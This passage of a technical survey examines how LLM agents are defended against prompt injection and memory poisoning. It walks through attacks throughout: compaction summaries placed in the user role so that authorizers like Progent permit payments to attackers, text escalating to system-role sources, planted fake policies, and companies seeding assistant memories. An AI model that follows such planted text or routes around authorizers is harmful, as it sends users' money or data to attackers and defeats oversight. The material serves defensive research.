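| Gives only the new details | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Also cites a recent order number | 40% | 20% | +20 points |
| Also urges immediate payment | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

The total variation distance is ½ × (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. An authorizer that accepts only notices with an order number accepts 40% of the genuine ones and 20% of the forged ones. If it also accepts plain notices, it accepts 90% of the genuine ones and 70% of the forged ones. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, the largest that a distance of 0.2 allows. An authorizer that accepts 90% of genuine notices must therefore accept at least 70% of forged ones.

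An attacker can also reduce the distance. For example, a fraudster who has read the firm's correspondence, like the attacker in ContextLure, could cite real order numbers more often. If the forgeries matched the genuine notices exactly, the distance would be zero and the authorizer would accept both equally often. The bound is less restrictive if genuine notices contain something a forger cannot reproduce. It does not apply if the firm checks the number another way, such as by phoning the supplier.

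Role labels help with part of this problem because they can separate the owner's message from an email, which lets an authorizer hold the assistant to an account number the owner has given. But a forged email gets the same label as a genuine one, because both arrive through the same mailbox.

### A summary in the user's position

Some authorizers work out permissions from the user's request so that they don't have to judge documents. In Progent, for example, a language model reads the request and the list of tools, then writes a policy specifying which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software enforces the policy. Progent treats the text in the latest user message position as the request, so the protection depends on the user having written that text.

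Compaction can put a summary written by a model where an authorizer would look for the user's request. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and in every one the software inserted the summary as a user message. The researchers had lowered the products' context limits so that compaction happened often, and they had added Progent to the tests themselves. The count therefore shows where these products place summaries, but not how often attackers benefit.

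Their banking example shows how this leads to a harmful permission. A user asks about spending in March, and one of the transactions the agent reads contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent refuses the transfer, because a question about spending does not call for one. When the session is compacted, the summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent then uses the summary to write a new policy that allows a transfer to the attacker.

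A controlled comparison supports this explanation. When the summary was in the user's position, 16 of 30 policies listed the attacker's account, compared with none of 28 when the same kind of summary was placed as a tool result. The researchers had Progent write a new policy for each request, whereas its own integrations write one per session. The summary could not influence a policy fixed at the start, but agents with a fixed policy completed only 7 of 60 second tasks, compared with 41 of 60 when the policy changed with each request.

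In the most telling test, the user gave the landlord's correct account number and then asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain information. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, and two other model calls turned each summary into a policy. Policies written by GPT-4o allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, and those written by GPT-5.5 did so in 59%. When either model worked from the user's own words instead of a summary, the policy never allowed that payment.

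The summaries caused this by recording the account in the notice next to the user's. An agent that then carried out the task under policies written from the summaries completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

The summarising models were much better at recognising planted instructions. When a summary kept the attacker's account from an injected instruction, the two models marked it as suspicious in 219 of 220 cases. They rarely marked an account that the attacker had written as plain data. This fits the bound, since a genuine notice often contains an account number but would not normally contain instructions to a language model. Such marks affect the policy, as adding one sentence that flagged the account as a possible injection cut the share of policies that listed it from 61% to 39%.

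Leaving the account out of the summary does not always prevent the transfer. Policies never listed an account that the summary had dropped, but some did not restrict the recipient, which allowed a transfer to anyone. Fei and colleagues wrote a compaction prompt to suppress account numbers and similar details, but policies still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking tests that used it.

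Progent is not the only defense with this weakness. AlignmentCheck, an auditor that compares an agent's actions with the user's message, flagged the attacker's transfer in 38 of 40 cases before compaction. After compaction, it allowed the transfer in 42 of 180 cases where the summary had kept the account and in 8 of 162 where it had not. CaMeL, which does not take permissions from the request, allowed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 cases.

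On October 15, 2026, OpenAI changed Guardian, Codex's reviewer, to attribute these summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues tested Guardian with a summary they had rewritten to list a payment to the attacker as a pending request from the user. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 such payments, and the later version approved none. The remedy Fei and colleagues propose, the witnessed-request gate, gives the authorizer the user's original messages instead of the summary.

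### Text that gains a higher rank

Compaction is one of many ways an outsider's text can end up under a label it should not have. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* examines how 12 agents, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, assemble their contexts. The paper calls it context privilege escalation when an attacker's text moves to a source with a higher-ranked role (for example, from a tool result to the system prompt) or a wider scope (for example, from one session to all of a user's projects).

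The researchers confirmed 282 sources from which these agents load text. Text from about 65% of them enters the context in the system role, which ranks highest. Codex and Claude Code give a project's instruction files the user role, while Cline, OpenClaw and four other agents give them the system role. Some agents also load file names or commit messages in high-ranked roles, although outsiders may have written them.

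The researchers tested 1,761 routes from one source to another with a higher rank or wider scope. In the first run, they put a harmless test instruction in the lower source, directing the agent to copy text to the higher one. They then removed the original instruction and restarted the agent on an unrelated task. On 58% of the routes, the agent loaded the copied text and followed it, whether the model was GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5.5.

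Each test began with the instruction already in place, sometimes in a source that few outsiders could reach, so that figure is not an outside attacker's success rate. But it does mean an authorizer cannot treat a high-ranked role as proof that a trusted person wrote the text. The developers of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions to reduce the problem.

### Planted documents that agents treat as rules

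A document can also seem authoritative because of how it is written. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted fake company policies in a document store shared by three agents. One agent retrieved the relevant policies, another summarised the obligations and the third wrote a report for executives. Each fake policy gave the agents a reason to include details that the real rules prohibited in these reports, such as customer or patient identifiers. The attacker needed only permission to upload a document, and the store kept no record of where documents came from.

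Of the 70 documents, 65 had a measurable effect. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agent cited the planted document in its reasoning as the authority for including the identifier, then included it. On average, the documents raised the share of outputs with a prohibited identifier by 51 to 69 percentage points, depending on the model. All five models were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), so a stronger model might question such a policy more often.

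Two of the four safety classifiers tested, including one trained specifically on memory poisoning, flagged nothing at any stage. In the detailed results, the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports, which contradicts the abstract's claim that all four found nothing.

An agent that writes company reports is supposed to follow company policy, so a filter cannot reject every document that tells the agent what to include. Whether a policy is binding depends on who issued it, and a forger can copy any statement of who that was. Siu and colleagues' note about Alice works like a planted policy, except that it asserts a right for one person rather than a rule for everyone.

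The confusion can also mislead people who investigate the harm. Ahad and colleagues applied an automated method for diagnosing agent failures to 64 cases that planted documents had caused, and it attributed every one to the model. They argue that a poisoned agent and a badly trained one can leave identical logs, so a company might retrain its model repeatedly while the planted document stays in the store.

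### Would better training be enough?

One argument against separate permission checks is that developers already train models to rank instructions by role and could improve that training. Wallace and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024, training GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and compares it to a 1970s computer security rule that untrusted input must not alter trusted behaviour. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a dataset for training frontier models to follow such a ranking. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data also teaches some of this ranking, because its conversations mostly show models following system and user messages.

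Training probably helps. In Louck's tests without any defence, attacks succeeded in 5% to 10% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 33% to 68% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the attacker disguised them. The summarising models' success at marking planted instructions also suggests that training helps.

Models can still mistake one role for another. Ye and colleagues put imitations of a model's own reasoning into user prompts and tool outputs, which raised attack success on frontier models from almost nothing to 60%. *When Context Gets Root* describes other attacks in which forged role labels inside tool output affected models' decisions. Siu and colleagues argue that training of this kind teaches a model to recognise known patterns of attack, which is easier than working out which input led to an action. Newer models may resist these particular forgeries.

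Even a model trained to always rank text by its role label would treat a compaction summary as the user's words, because the software labels it that way. Fei and colleagues make this point about their own results, in which the label was wrong. The same model would also follow an attacker's text that had moved into the system role. The software has to prevent this by assigning labels correctly, because training the model doesn't change how the software labels text.

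Ranking instructions also does little to protect against false data. The supplier's email contains no instruction that conflicts with the owner's request, so a model that ranks every instruction correctly can still send the money to the fraudster.

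## Deciding permission outside the model

The printing firm can confirm from its own records, but not from the wording of the supplier's email, that it approved the new account. Several designs therefore let the model propose an action but leave the decision to an authorizer outside the model. The authorizer uses records that text in the context cannot change, such as a supplier register, a table of permissions or a log of where each memory entry came from.

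In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove an extreme case of the text-only bound from Fei and colleagues. When an attacker's text is identical to a colleague's, a fixed rule based only on the text and the request cannot allow one and refuse the other. They also show that a table of permissions does not show which of two permitted actions the user wanted. The model still has to choose, and the authorizer only limits the choice.

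### Biba, reference monitors and capabilities

These designs apply ideas about fifty years old, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Biba's 1977 integrity model gives every program and piece of data a level of trustworthiness. In one version, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level, and no program may write to anything above its own level. An agent that has read an outsider's email would therefore be unable to authorise a payment until a trusted source endorsed it.

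Anderson's reference monitor, from 1972, is software that checks every access against a policy. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. Hardy proposed capabilities to prevent a compiler from being tricked into misusing its permissions. For an agent, the equivalent of a capability is a permit for one particular payment, which text in an email cannot forge.

Conflux is a stricter relative of Biba's model. Where Biba lowers a single level, Conflux keeps the identity of every principal whose information influenced an action and requires all of them to have permission for it. Let $I(a)$ be the recorded principals that influenced action $a$, and let $P(u,a)$ mean that principal $u$ may perform $a$. Then:

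$$\text{allow}(a) \iff I(a) \neq \varnothing \;\land\; P(u,a) \text{ for every } u \in I(a)$$

In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. The update runs only if both Ava and Ben are allowed to change that record. Under the same rule, the authorizer would refuse even an honest payment at the printing firm, because the supplier's invoice sets the amount and the supplier has no right to move the firm's money. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about usefulness. Their AgentDojo runs covered only tasks that read data, so there is no evidence yet of how many real actions the rule would let through.

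### Fixing authority when the agent writes to memory

Louck's design, TMA-NM, gives outside information a way to take effect. When the agent stores an entry, a software monitor records the entry's origin, based on the channel it arrived on, and sets what the entry may do. An entry from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, and the agent's own notes can inform an answer. Text from outside cannot support an action by itself, but it may appear in an answer with its source shown.

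Anything derived from outside text is also untrusted, so the assistant's note about the supplier's new account is untrusted however it is worded. The monitor trusts a tool result only if the tool is on an approved list and everything that went into the call was trusted. This rule doesn't cover untrusted text already stored in the tool's data. If a clerk pasted the fraudster's email into a comment field in the accounts program last month, a lookup by supplier name would have only trusted inputs, so the monitor would treat the pasted email as trusted. The firm would have to leave that program, or at least its comment field, off the approved list.

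An untrusted value can gain authority in two ways: at least two independent trusted sources, such as the firm's register and the bank, can confirm it, or the user can approve the action. Sources count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. The user's approval is a single-use token tied to the tool, value, amount and time, so it becomes invalid if the account changes between approval and payment.

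When the model proposes an action, the monitor works through these steps:

1. Take the value that matters for security, here the account number.
2. Collect the retrieved untrusted entries that support this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. If the user has freshly approved this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
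5. Otherwise, refuse.

The table applies the steps to the supplier, whose real account ends in 41.

| Proposed payment | Untrusted entries supporting it | Trusted confirmations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 41, taken from the register | None | Not needed | Allowed |
| To 77, taken from the March note | The note | None | Refused unless the owner approves |
| To 77, after the fraudster sends three matching emails | The note and three emails | None | Refused unless the owner approves |
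| To 77, after a genuine change that the register and the bank confirm | The note | Two | Allowed |
| To 77, after a genuine change that only the register shows | The note | One | Refused unless the owner approves |

The steps leave one common case unclear. Suppose the memory also holds a note from an old invoice that correctly gives the account as 41. Under a literal reading of step 2, the note is an untrusted entry that supports 41 and the register is only one confirmation, so the owner must approve a routine payment. But Louck writes elsewhere that values from a trusted tool need no approval. To apply that rule, the monitor would have to know whether the model took the number from the register or the note, and Louck lists this as an unsolved problem for agents whose internal data flow the monitor cannot observe. One of the supporting studies traced values to their sources by matching text,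 which a disguised value could evade. An attacker might also split a value into fragments that the model joins as it reasons.

### Louck's proofs and tests

The second and third theorems concern the same small system as the first. According to the second, untrusted text can cause an action if the monitor does not record origin at the time of writing. Louck calls this recording necessary "within the model", so the theorem does not rule out a secure design of a different kind.

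The third theorem is that with recorded origins and the two-source rule, none of the system's 3,270 reachable states breaks the security condition. Louck also confirmed with the model checker that no single step breaks the condition from any state that satisfies it, including states the system would never reach. An argument by hand extends this to any number of entries and sessions. The result follows closely from how Louck defined the rule, because paraphrasing changes only the text, which the monitor never reads, and the test for allowing an action is the security condition itself. It still shows that no sequence of writing, paraphrasing and confirming gets around the rule, as long as the labels are correct.

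Louck then compared TMA-NM with versions of other defences on eight models. The laundered attacks used all three of Louck's routes for hiding where a text came from.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions run without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
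| Following links to the source | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Labels within one session, as in CaMeL and Fides | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Louck wrote the tested versions of the competing defences. The one modelled on CaMeL and Fides treats all stored memory as clean, so it could not do better than no defence. TMA-NM's 0% also follows largely from its design, because the monitor blocks every action of the kind the test counts.

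The ablation is more informative about what each part does. Against an undefended agent, blatant attacks succeeded in 44% of attempts, disguised attacks in 28%, and attacks written with knowledge of the design in 22%. Without recorded origins, TMA-NM did no better than the undefended agent. Without the two-source route, attack success stayed at 0%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing a third part, a tamper-evident log of every decision, changed neither figure, because the log only helps people audit the system later.

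Louck also reproduced four published attacks, including MemoryGraft and Trojan Hippo. They succeeded in 38.2% of attempts on the undefended agent and in none of 1,152 attempts under TMA-NM. In another test, with the monitor running on top of the memory system Mem0, the undefended agent acted on poisoned text in half of 96 episodes and the protected agent in none. The labels survived Mem0's rewriting because the monitor kept them in a record separate from the stored text.

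### Full legitimate use or less than 10% recall

Louck reports that TMA-NM allows 100% of legitimate actions. Li and colleagues, who built SAFE-Mem, measured recall between 2.0% and 9.6% for TMA-NM, depending on the model. Both figures can be right because Louck and Li's team measured different things and ran the monitor differently.

Louck's 100% covers actions whose value already had two trusted confirmations. The last column of the table covers legitimate actions without them, and TMA-NM ran none of these without asking. Louck treats this as correct behaviour, since each action needs only a one-time approval from the user, but a firm would count those approvals as extra work. Louck also acknowledges that nobody has measured how often routine actions have two independent sources. The printing firm may have only one, its register.

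Li and colleagues measured recall on 249 explicit requests to remember something, not on actions. They used Louck's monitor but applied it strictly, so that it withheld every entry derived from external content even when the user only asked a question. The requests in MPBench usually come with a web page, an email or a document, so the strict version withheld nearly everything. On LoCoMo, whose conversations contain no outside documents, it left accuracy almost unchanged. In the health-record test, it stopped every MINJA attack but removed 70.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, about as many as giving each user a separate store.

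Li and colleagues also tested a version that checks only security-relevant values, which is closer to Louck's description of the design. The attack success rate on MPBench was 39.4%. This does not contradict Louck's 0% either, because MPBench counts an answer that endorses the planted memory as a successful attack, and Louck excludes answers from what TMA-NM protects. A firm that uses TMA-NM to check actions would keep its assistant's memory, but some actions would need approval. The assistant would lose most of its recall only if the firm also used the same labels to protect answers.

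### Carrying the user's words past compaction

TMA-NM protects entries in long-term memory. The witnessed-request gate by Fei and colleagues deals with compaction inside a session. With this gate, the agent reads the model's summary, while the authorizer reads the user's original messages.

To make this safe, the software attaches a witness to each user message as it arrives. A witness is a short code that only someone with a secret key can compute. For message number $i$:

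$$w_i = \text{MAC}_{K}(\text{session},\, i,\, \text{origin},\, \text{text}_i)$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, and $K$ is the key. At compaction, trusted software copies every witnessed message word for word and computes one more code over the whole list:

$$\sigma = \text{MAC}_{K'}(\text{session},\, b,\, m,\, r_1, \dots, r_m)$$

Here $b$ is the number of the compaction, $m$ is the number of witnessed messages so far, and each $r_i$ is a message with its witness. Before the authorizer writes a policy, the gate checks the witnesses, the order of the list and whether any message is missing. If a check fails, the authorizer gets nothing and permits no calls.

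The witnesses prevent an attacker from forging a message from the owner, the code over the list prevents them from replaying last month's genuine instruction to pay, and the count prevents them from dropping a later message in which the owner cancelled the payment. Fei and colleagues prove that, if nobody can forge the codes, the authorizer receives either exactly the user's messages in order or nothing. An attacker can therefore block the agent's work but cannot write any of the text that the policy is based on.

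They re-ran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes after compaction, with Progent as the authorizer.

| What the authorizer reads | What the agent reads | Policies naming the attacker | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Only the latest user message | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
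| User's messages, through the gate | Summary, as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages, through the gate | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, without compaction | Full transcript | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The gate stopped every attack while the agent read the summary, and the one attack that succeeded in the fifth row had also succeeded without compaction. But just moving the summary out of the user's position did almost as well here, with no successful attacks and 18 tasks completed. The gate's advantage is clearer in the rent test. A policy based on only the latest message did not restrict the recipient in any session. With the gate, the authorizer still had the landlord's account number from the user's earlier message, and it blocked all 34 attempts to pay the attacker.

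Fei and colleagues tried eight further attacks on the gate itself, such as replaying, reordering or deleting the user's messages, and ran each on 76 banking transcripts. In all 608 trials, the authorizer received either the user's exact messages or nothing. A simpler filter, modelled on the one OpenAI uses in Codex, passed the same text as the gate in all 40 episodes but accepted replayed messages when the records went through a file that the agent could write to. The attacks tested whether the records arrive intact, not whether an attacker could fool the user into sending a harmful request. The gate also treats text that a user pastes into a message as the user's own. Its checks take less than half a millisecond per request. The team has so far tested it only on replayed sessions, not in a working product.

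### Checking each part of a tool call

A single tool call can mix values that deserve different levels of trust. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, therefore proposes checking the parts separately. The system, CXI, divides a call's fields into protected ones, which affect what happens in the world, and inert ones, which only carry text. Text that an outsider could write may fill a protected field only through a typed release. This is a value that trusted code has checked and approved for that one field. With $W$ for text an outsider can write, $D$ for a typed release and $X$ for a protected field, the rule is:

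$$W \not\to X \quad \text{unless} \quad W \to D \to X$$

For example, a file path from an error log may fill the field that names the file to repair, but it cannot determine which tool is called. Nor can the word "approved" in the log fill the approval field.

The call also needs permission, since valid fields do not show that the action should happen now or be repeated. CXI requires a single-use permit for each call. For payloads that change how a system behaves, such as program patches or database commands, it also requires approval of the exact effect. All these approvals refer to one fixed description of the action, so nobody can reuse them for a different action.

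A policy for the supplier payment might look like this:

| Part of the call | What may supply it |
|---|---|
| Payment tool | The firm's policy for this task |
| Recipient's account | The supplier register |
| Amount | A number from the invoice, after a check against a limit |
| Payment reference | Any text, as inert data |
| Whether to pay, and how often | A permit for one payment, based on the owner's request |

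This policy accepts the invoice's amount but rejects its account number, a distinction Conflux's rule cannot make. The payment reference is safe only while nothing acts on it. If another agent later reads the reference, CXI treats it as untrusted text again.

In 400 coding episodes, no call ran with an unauthorised field, effect or permit, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 episodes, the software could not read the model's output in 73, the intended effect was not authorised in 61, and the agent acted with permission but failed the task in 35. On AgentDojo, all 204 calls that ran under CXI's full checks were authorised. In one set of 300 adversarial choices, the models proposed an unauthorised field value 196 times, and none of these proposals ran.

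Smaller tests suggest that the parts of CXI do different jobs. A version that checked fields but did not track single-use permits rejected 10 of 20 attacks, a version that tracked permits but did not check fields rejected 8, and the full system rejected all 20. Each version was a simplified stand-in written for the comparison.

"Unauthorised" here means contrary to the policy, so these results depend on the policy being well written. An audit of the policies for 24 types of endpoint, with 149 fields in total, found 18 problems, including approvals expressed in ordinary language and payloads that nobody had marked as affecting the outcome. Santos-Grueiro reports that none of the problems remained as a blocker in the final policies, but the system's designer wrote those policies, and a small firm would probably make more mistakes.

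### Signed prompts and memory

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, use signatures to stop an agent's permissions from growing as it breaks a task into smaller ones. Each prompt carries a signed record of the prompt it came from, the user's original request and a policy. When an agent derives a new prompt, software combines the policies of the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation. With $A$ for the allowed resources and $D$ for the forbidden ones:

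$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{tool}} \cap A_{\text{org}} \qquad D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{parent}} \cup D_{\text{tool}} \cup D_{\text{org}}$$

The new prompt may use only what all three allow and nothing that any of them forbids. Most of the paper's four theorems follow directly from this rule. Permissions can never grow along a chain of prompts, and a resource that the first prompt forbids stays forbidden. The remaining theorem limits the length of the chain.

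The agent's stored state gets a similar protection, called authenticated context. After each operation, software computes a new fingerprint $H$ from the previous fingerprint, the signature $s$ on the request that authorised the operation, and the result:

$$H_{n+1} = \text{SHA256}(H_n \,\Vert\, s \,\Vert\, \text{result})$$

SHA256 is a standard function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output, and $\Vert$ joins pieces of data end to end. If someone inserts or changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The mismatch would probably reveal an attack like MemoryTrap, in which a script overwrote Claude Code's memory files directly, as long as the script could not use the signing key. Like the signed task records that Srivastava and He suggest, the fingerprints would not expose the supplier's email, because the assistant itself stored the false number.

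Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms. They describe one representative attack for each category and do not give the number of trials, so the figure is weak evidence about attackers who adapt. They name writing policies as the biggest limitation. A policy that lets the assistant pay suppliers, without restricting the account, would allow the fraudulent transfer even if every signature were valid.

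### Attackers who know the defence

Earlier tests of filters and specially trained models, which used fixed attacks, also found attack success near zero. Nasr and colleagues later let attackers adapt to each of twelve defences, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most results for authorizers also come from tests with fixed attacks. They ran an adaptive test on Progent, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo areas.

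Progent can widen its policy after reading a tool result, and a language model decides whether to do so. The adaptive attack targeted this decision by presenting the harmful action as a routine part of the task that the user had already authorised.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
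| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the ordinary one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey, so the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They also tried only one template and did not optimise it automatically. Progent's developers had found similarly low rates, about 0.5% to 4.2%, when they attacked the same step and simulated a user who approved everything.

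With the defence, task completion fell by about two-fifths and the agent needed roughly 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks on which Progent and similar defences blocked too much.

No test in this study covered an attack that uses only permitted tools. The supplier fraud is such an attack, because the owner did ask for a payment. A list of permitted tools does not protect against it unless the policy also fixes the recipient.

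### Asking the owner

When the records do not settle a case, most of these designs ask the user to decide. TMA-NM's single-use approval ensures that the payment that runs is the one the owner approved, but not that the owner checked the account number. If the firm's only trusted source is its register, every unconfirmed change of account goes to the owner for approval, and an owner who has also read the fraudster's email may well approve it.

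Frequent approval requests can tire users, and Narisetty and colleagues add that an attacker can target the judgement of the person who answers. In Louck's design, the number of trusted sources that must confirm an action determines how often the user has to step in. An action backed by two sources runs automatically if the rule requires two, but needs the user's approval if it requires three. Louck recommends two sources for routine, reversible actions, three or more for large payments, and user approval for the highest tier, where a mistake would do the most harm.

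If the model writes the question the owner sees, poisoned text can shape it, for example by describing the new account as already verified. Software can instead build the question from the proposed call and the stored records. For the March email, it might show that the payment goes to an account ending in 77, that the register lists one ending in 41, and that the new number came from an email. None of the tests described here measured how well people answer such questions.

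Law and company rules also limit what a user can approve. Conflux treats a user's consent as separate from permission, so an employee who is not authorized to make payments cannot gain that authority by clicking "yes".

### Labels, trusted tools and missing values

An authorizer that ignores a text's wording depends entirely on the text's label. Louck assumes that the monitor always records the true channel and that each channel is authenticated, for instance through signed tool responses. Real systems may not meet these assumptions, both because of the problem of pasted emails and because a developer may forget to label a source. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Fides treats unlabeled sources as trusted by default.

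The trusted tools also must not be compromised. Louck tested this by letting an attacker control some of the sources that confirm a value. When the monitor required two confirmations, one compromised source was not enough, but 67% of attacks succeeded with two independent compromised sources. Requiring three confirmations brought this back to zero. Attacks also failed when the two compromised sources shared an administrator or a data supplier, because the monitor counted them as one.

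However, the two-source rule applies only when an untrusted entry supports the value. If a fraudster breaks into the supplier register and changes the account there, the false number comes from the register itself, so step 2 finds no untrusted entry and the payment runs without a second check or a question to the owner. The firm could require two sources for every change of account, regardless of where it came from, but this would mean more approvals.

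Finally, the authorizer needs a source for any values the user leaves out. The owner's request to pay the latest invoice contains neither an account number nor an amount, so the witnessed-request gate cannot supply them even if it preserves the request perfectly. Fei and colleagues prove that the text-only bound still applies to such values unless the software can authenticate the document that supplies them. Their gate can accept a trusted tool's output field by field, so it could accept the account field from the register but not the comment field. If a new supplier is not yet in the register, the only account number may be the one on the invoice. Someone at the firm then has to check that number by another route before the authorizer has a trusted number to compare against.

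## What poisoned context can still influence

If the payment software takes account numbers only from the supplier register, the March email cannot redirect the money. Poisoned text can still affect what the assistant tells the owner and which permitted action it proposes. TMA-NM's guarantee does not cover the assistant's answers. SAFE-Mem filters answers but still lets the assistant report what an outsider's email said.

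Suppose a rival paper merchant, also on the firm's approved list, falsely states on its website that the usual supplier is about to stop making recycled paper. If the assistant reads the page while comparing prices and stores the claim, it could then do harm in several ways without taking a forbidden action.

| Harm | What the assistant might do | Why a permission check allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased answer | Tell the owner that the usual supplier is a risky choice | An answer involves no tool call |
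| Poor choice among permitted options | Order from the rival at a higher price | The firm has approved both merchants |
| Omitted fact | Leave the usual supplier's discount out of a comparison | The check does not read the comparison |
| Misleading summary for the approver | Ask the owner to approve the order because the usual supplier cannot deliver | The owner has the authority to approve it |

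An attack can also cause omissions as a side effect. Yang and colleagues found that, for three of the five memory systems in MemoryDojo, poisoning made the agent worse at recalling earlier harmless conversations.

### Companies that plant recommendations

In *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, Microsoft (2026) describes companies trying to plant favourable memories in people's AI assistants. A "Summarize with AI" button on a website opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant does so, it may favour the company in later conversations.

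Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, including a security vendor. Developers of free tools for making such buttons advertise the buttons as a way to get cited more often by AI assistants.

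These counts show that companies tried to influence assistants, but not that they succeeded. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the text or how many answers changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of an executive who commits millions on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

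These links put the request in the user's input box, so they can get past defences based on origin, as a pasted email can, unless the software records that the text came from a link.

There is better evidence that a biased assistant can change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with a search engine that ranked those books higher, and 26.8% with a chatbot that listed them first. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, the figure rose to 61.2%, yet only 22.3% of those participants reported any bias. A stored note would probably have a weaker effect than a direct instruction to sell.

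### Who may say what about whom

The rival merchant's false claim contains no instruction, and its recorded origin is correct. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) study such claims in *Standing, Not Truth*, using agents that choose between software packages. In their attack, a publisher uses its own package's description to make a false claim about a competing package, for example that it is no longer maintained.

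Their defence asks whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim, which they call standing. Let $s$ be the speaker, $u$ the subject of the claim, $p$ the property it concerns and $v$ the value it gives. Then:

$$\text{admissible}(s,u,p,v) \iff s=u \;\lor\; s\in\text{Authority}(p)$$

$\text{Authority}(p)$ is the set of parties that the platform allows to state property $p$ about others. The rival merchant may therefore state its own prices, but not that the usual supplier is dropping a product. The decision doesn't depend on $v$, so nobody has to establish whether the claim is true. But a language model has to extract the claim and its subject from ordinary prose, and it can make mistakes. If the software finds an inadmissible claim, it removes that sentence and the agent chooses again.

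Louck and colleagues tested this on 72 cases, each with two competing packages. Details such as the last release date favoured the honest package, while the other package's description contained the false sentence. The attack succeeded in 131 of 144 decisions across two models. The table shows how many of those attacks each defence stopped and how many of 348 choices between real packages it changed.

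| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check, remove the sentence | 130 | 0 |
| Standing check, remove the whole description | 131 | 0 |
| Remove every description | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard, which tests how text influenced the choice | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL, strict policy | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, permissive policy | 0 | 0 |

CaMeL has no policies for package registries, so Louck and colleagues wrote them. The strict policy blocked every task because every package name came from a search.

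The standing check flagged only 6 of 645 pairs of real product descriptions. Its success against the attacks is less informative, because the researchers built every attack around the kind of claim the check looks for. It also flagged 89 of 90 attacks from an earlier shopping benchmark. The paper attributes that benchmark to another group, but its reference list credits the benchmark to the paper's own three authors. In a harder test, the researchers told a model how the check worked and had it write attacks to evade it. These attacks changed only 6 of 348 decisions, mostly because their wording had become too vague to persuade the agent.

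On 13 further models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, ranging from none with GPT-5.5 to 87.5% with Mistral Nemo. After the software removed the false sentence, 10.3% of the successful attacks still ended with the attacker's package. Some of these choices had other causes, since 6.6% ended the same way when the software removed the whole description. Attacks survived on seven of the 13 models, although the researchers had predicted at most one.

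The rule has gaps that matter for the printing firm. It allows a seller's false claims about its own products, and it cannot detect what a seller leaves out. It would also remove a true warning about another company's product unless the platform had authorised whoever gave it. Finally, it works only if the speaker's identity is verified. A package registry records who published each entry, but a stored note may no longer show who wrote it. If the software accepts the forged March email as the supplier's, the supplier appears to be speaking about its own account, and the rule allows the claim.

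### Showing where a claim came from

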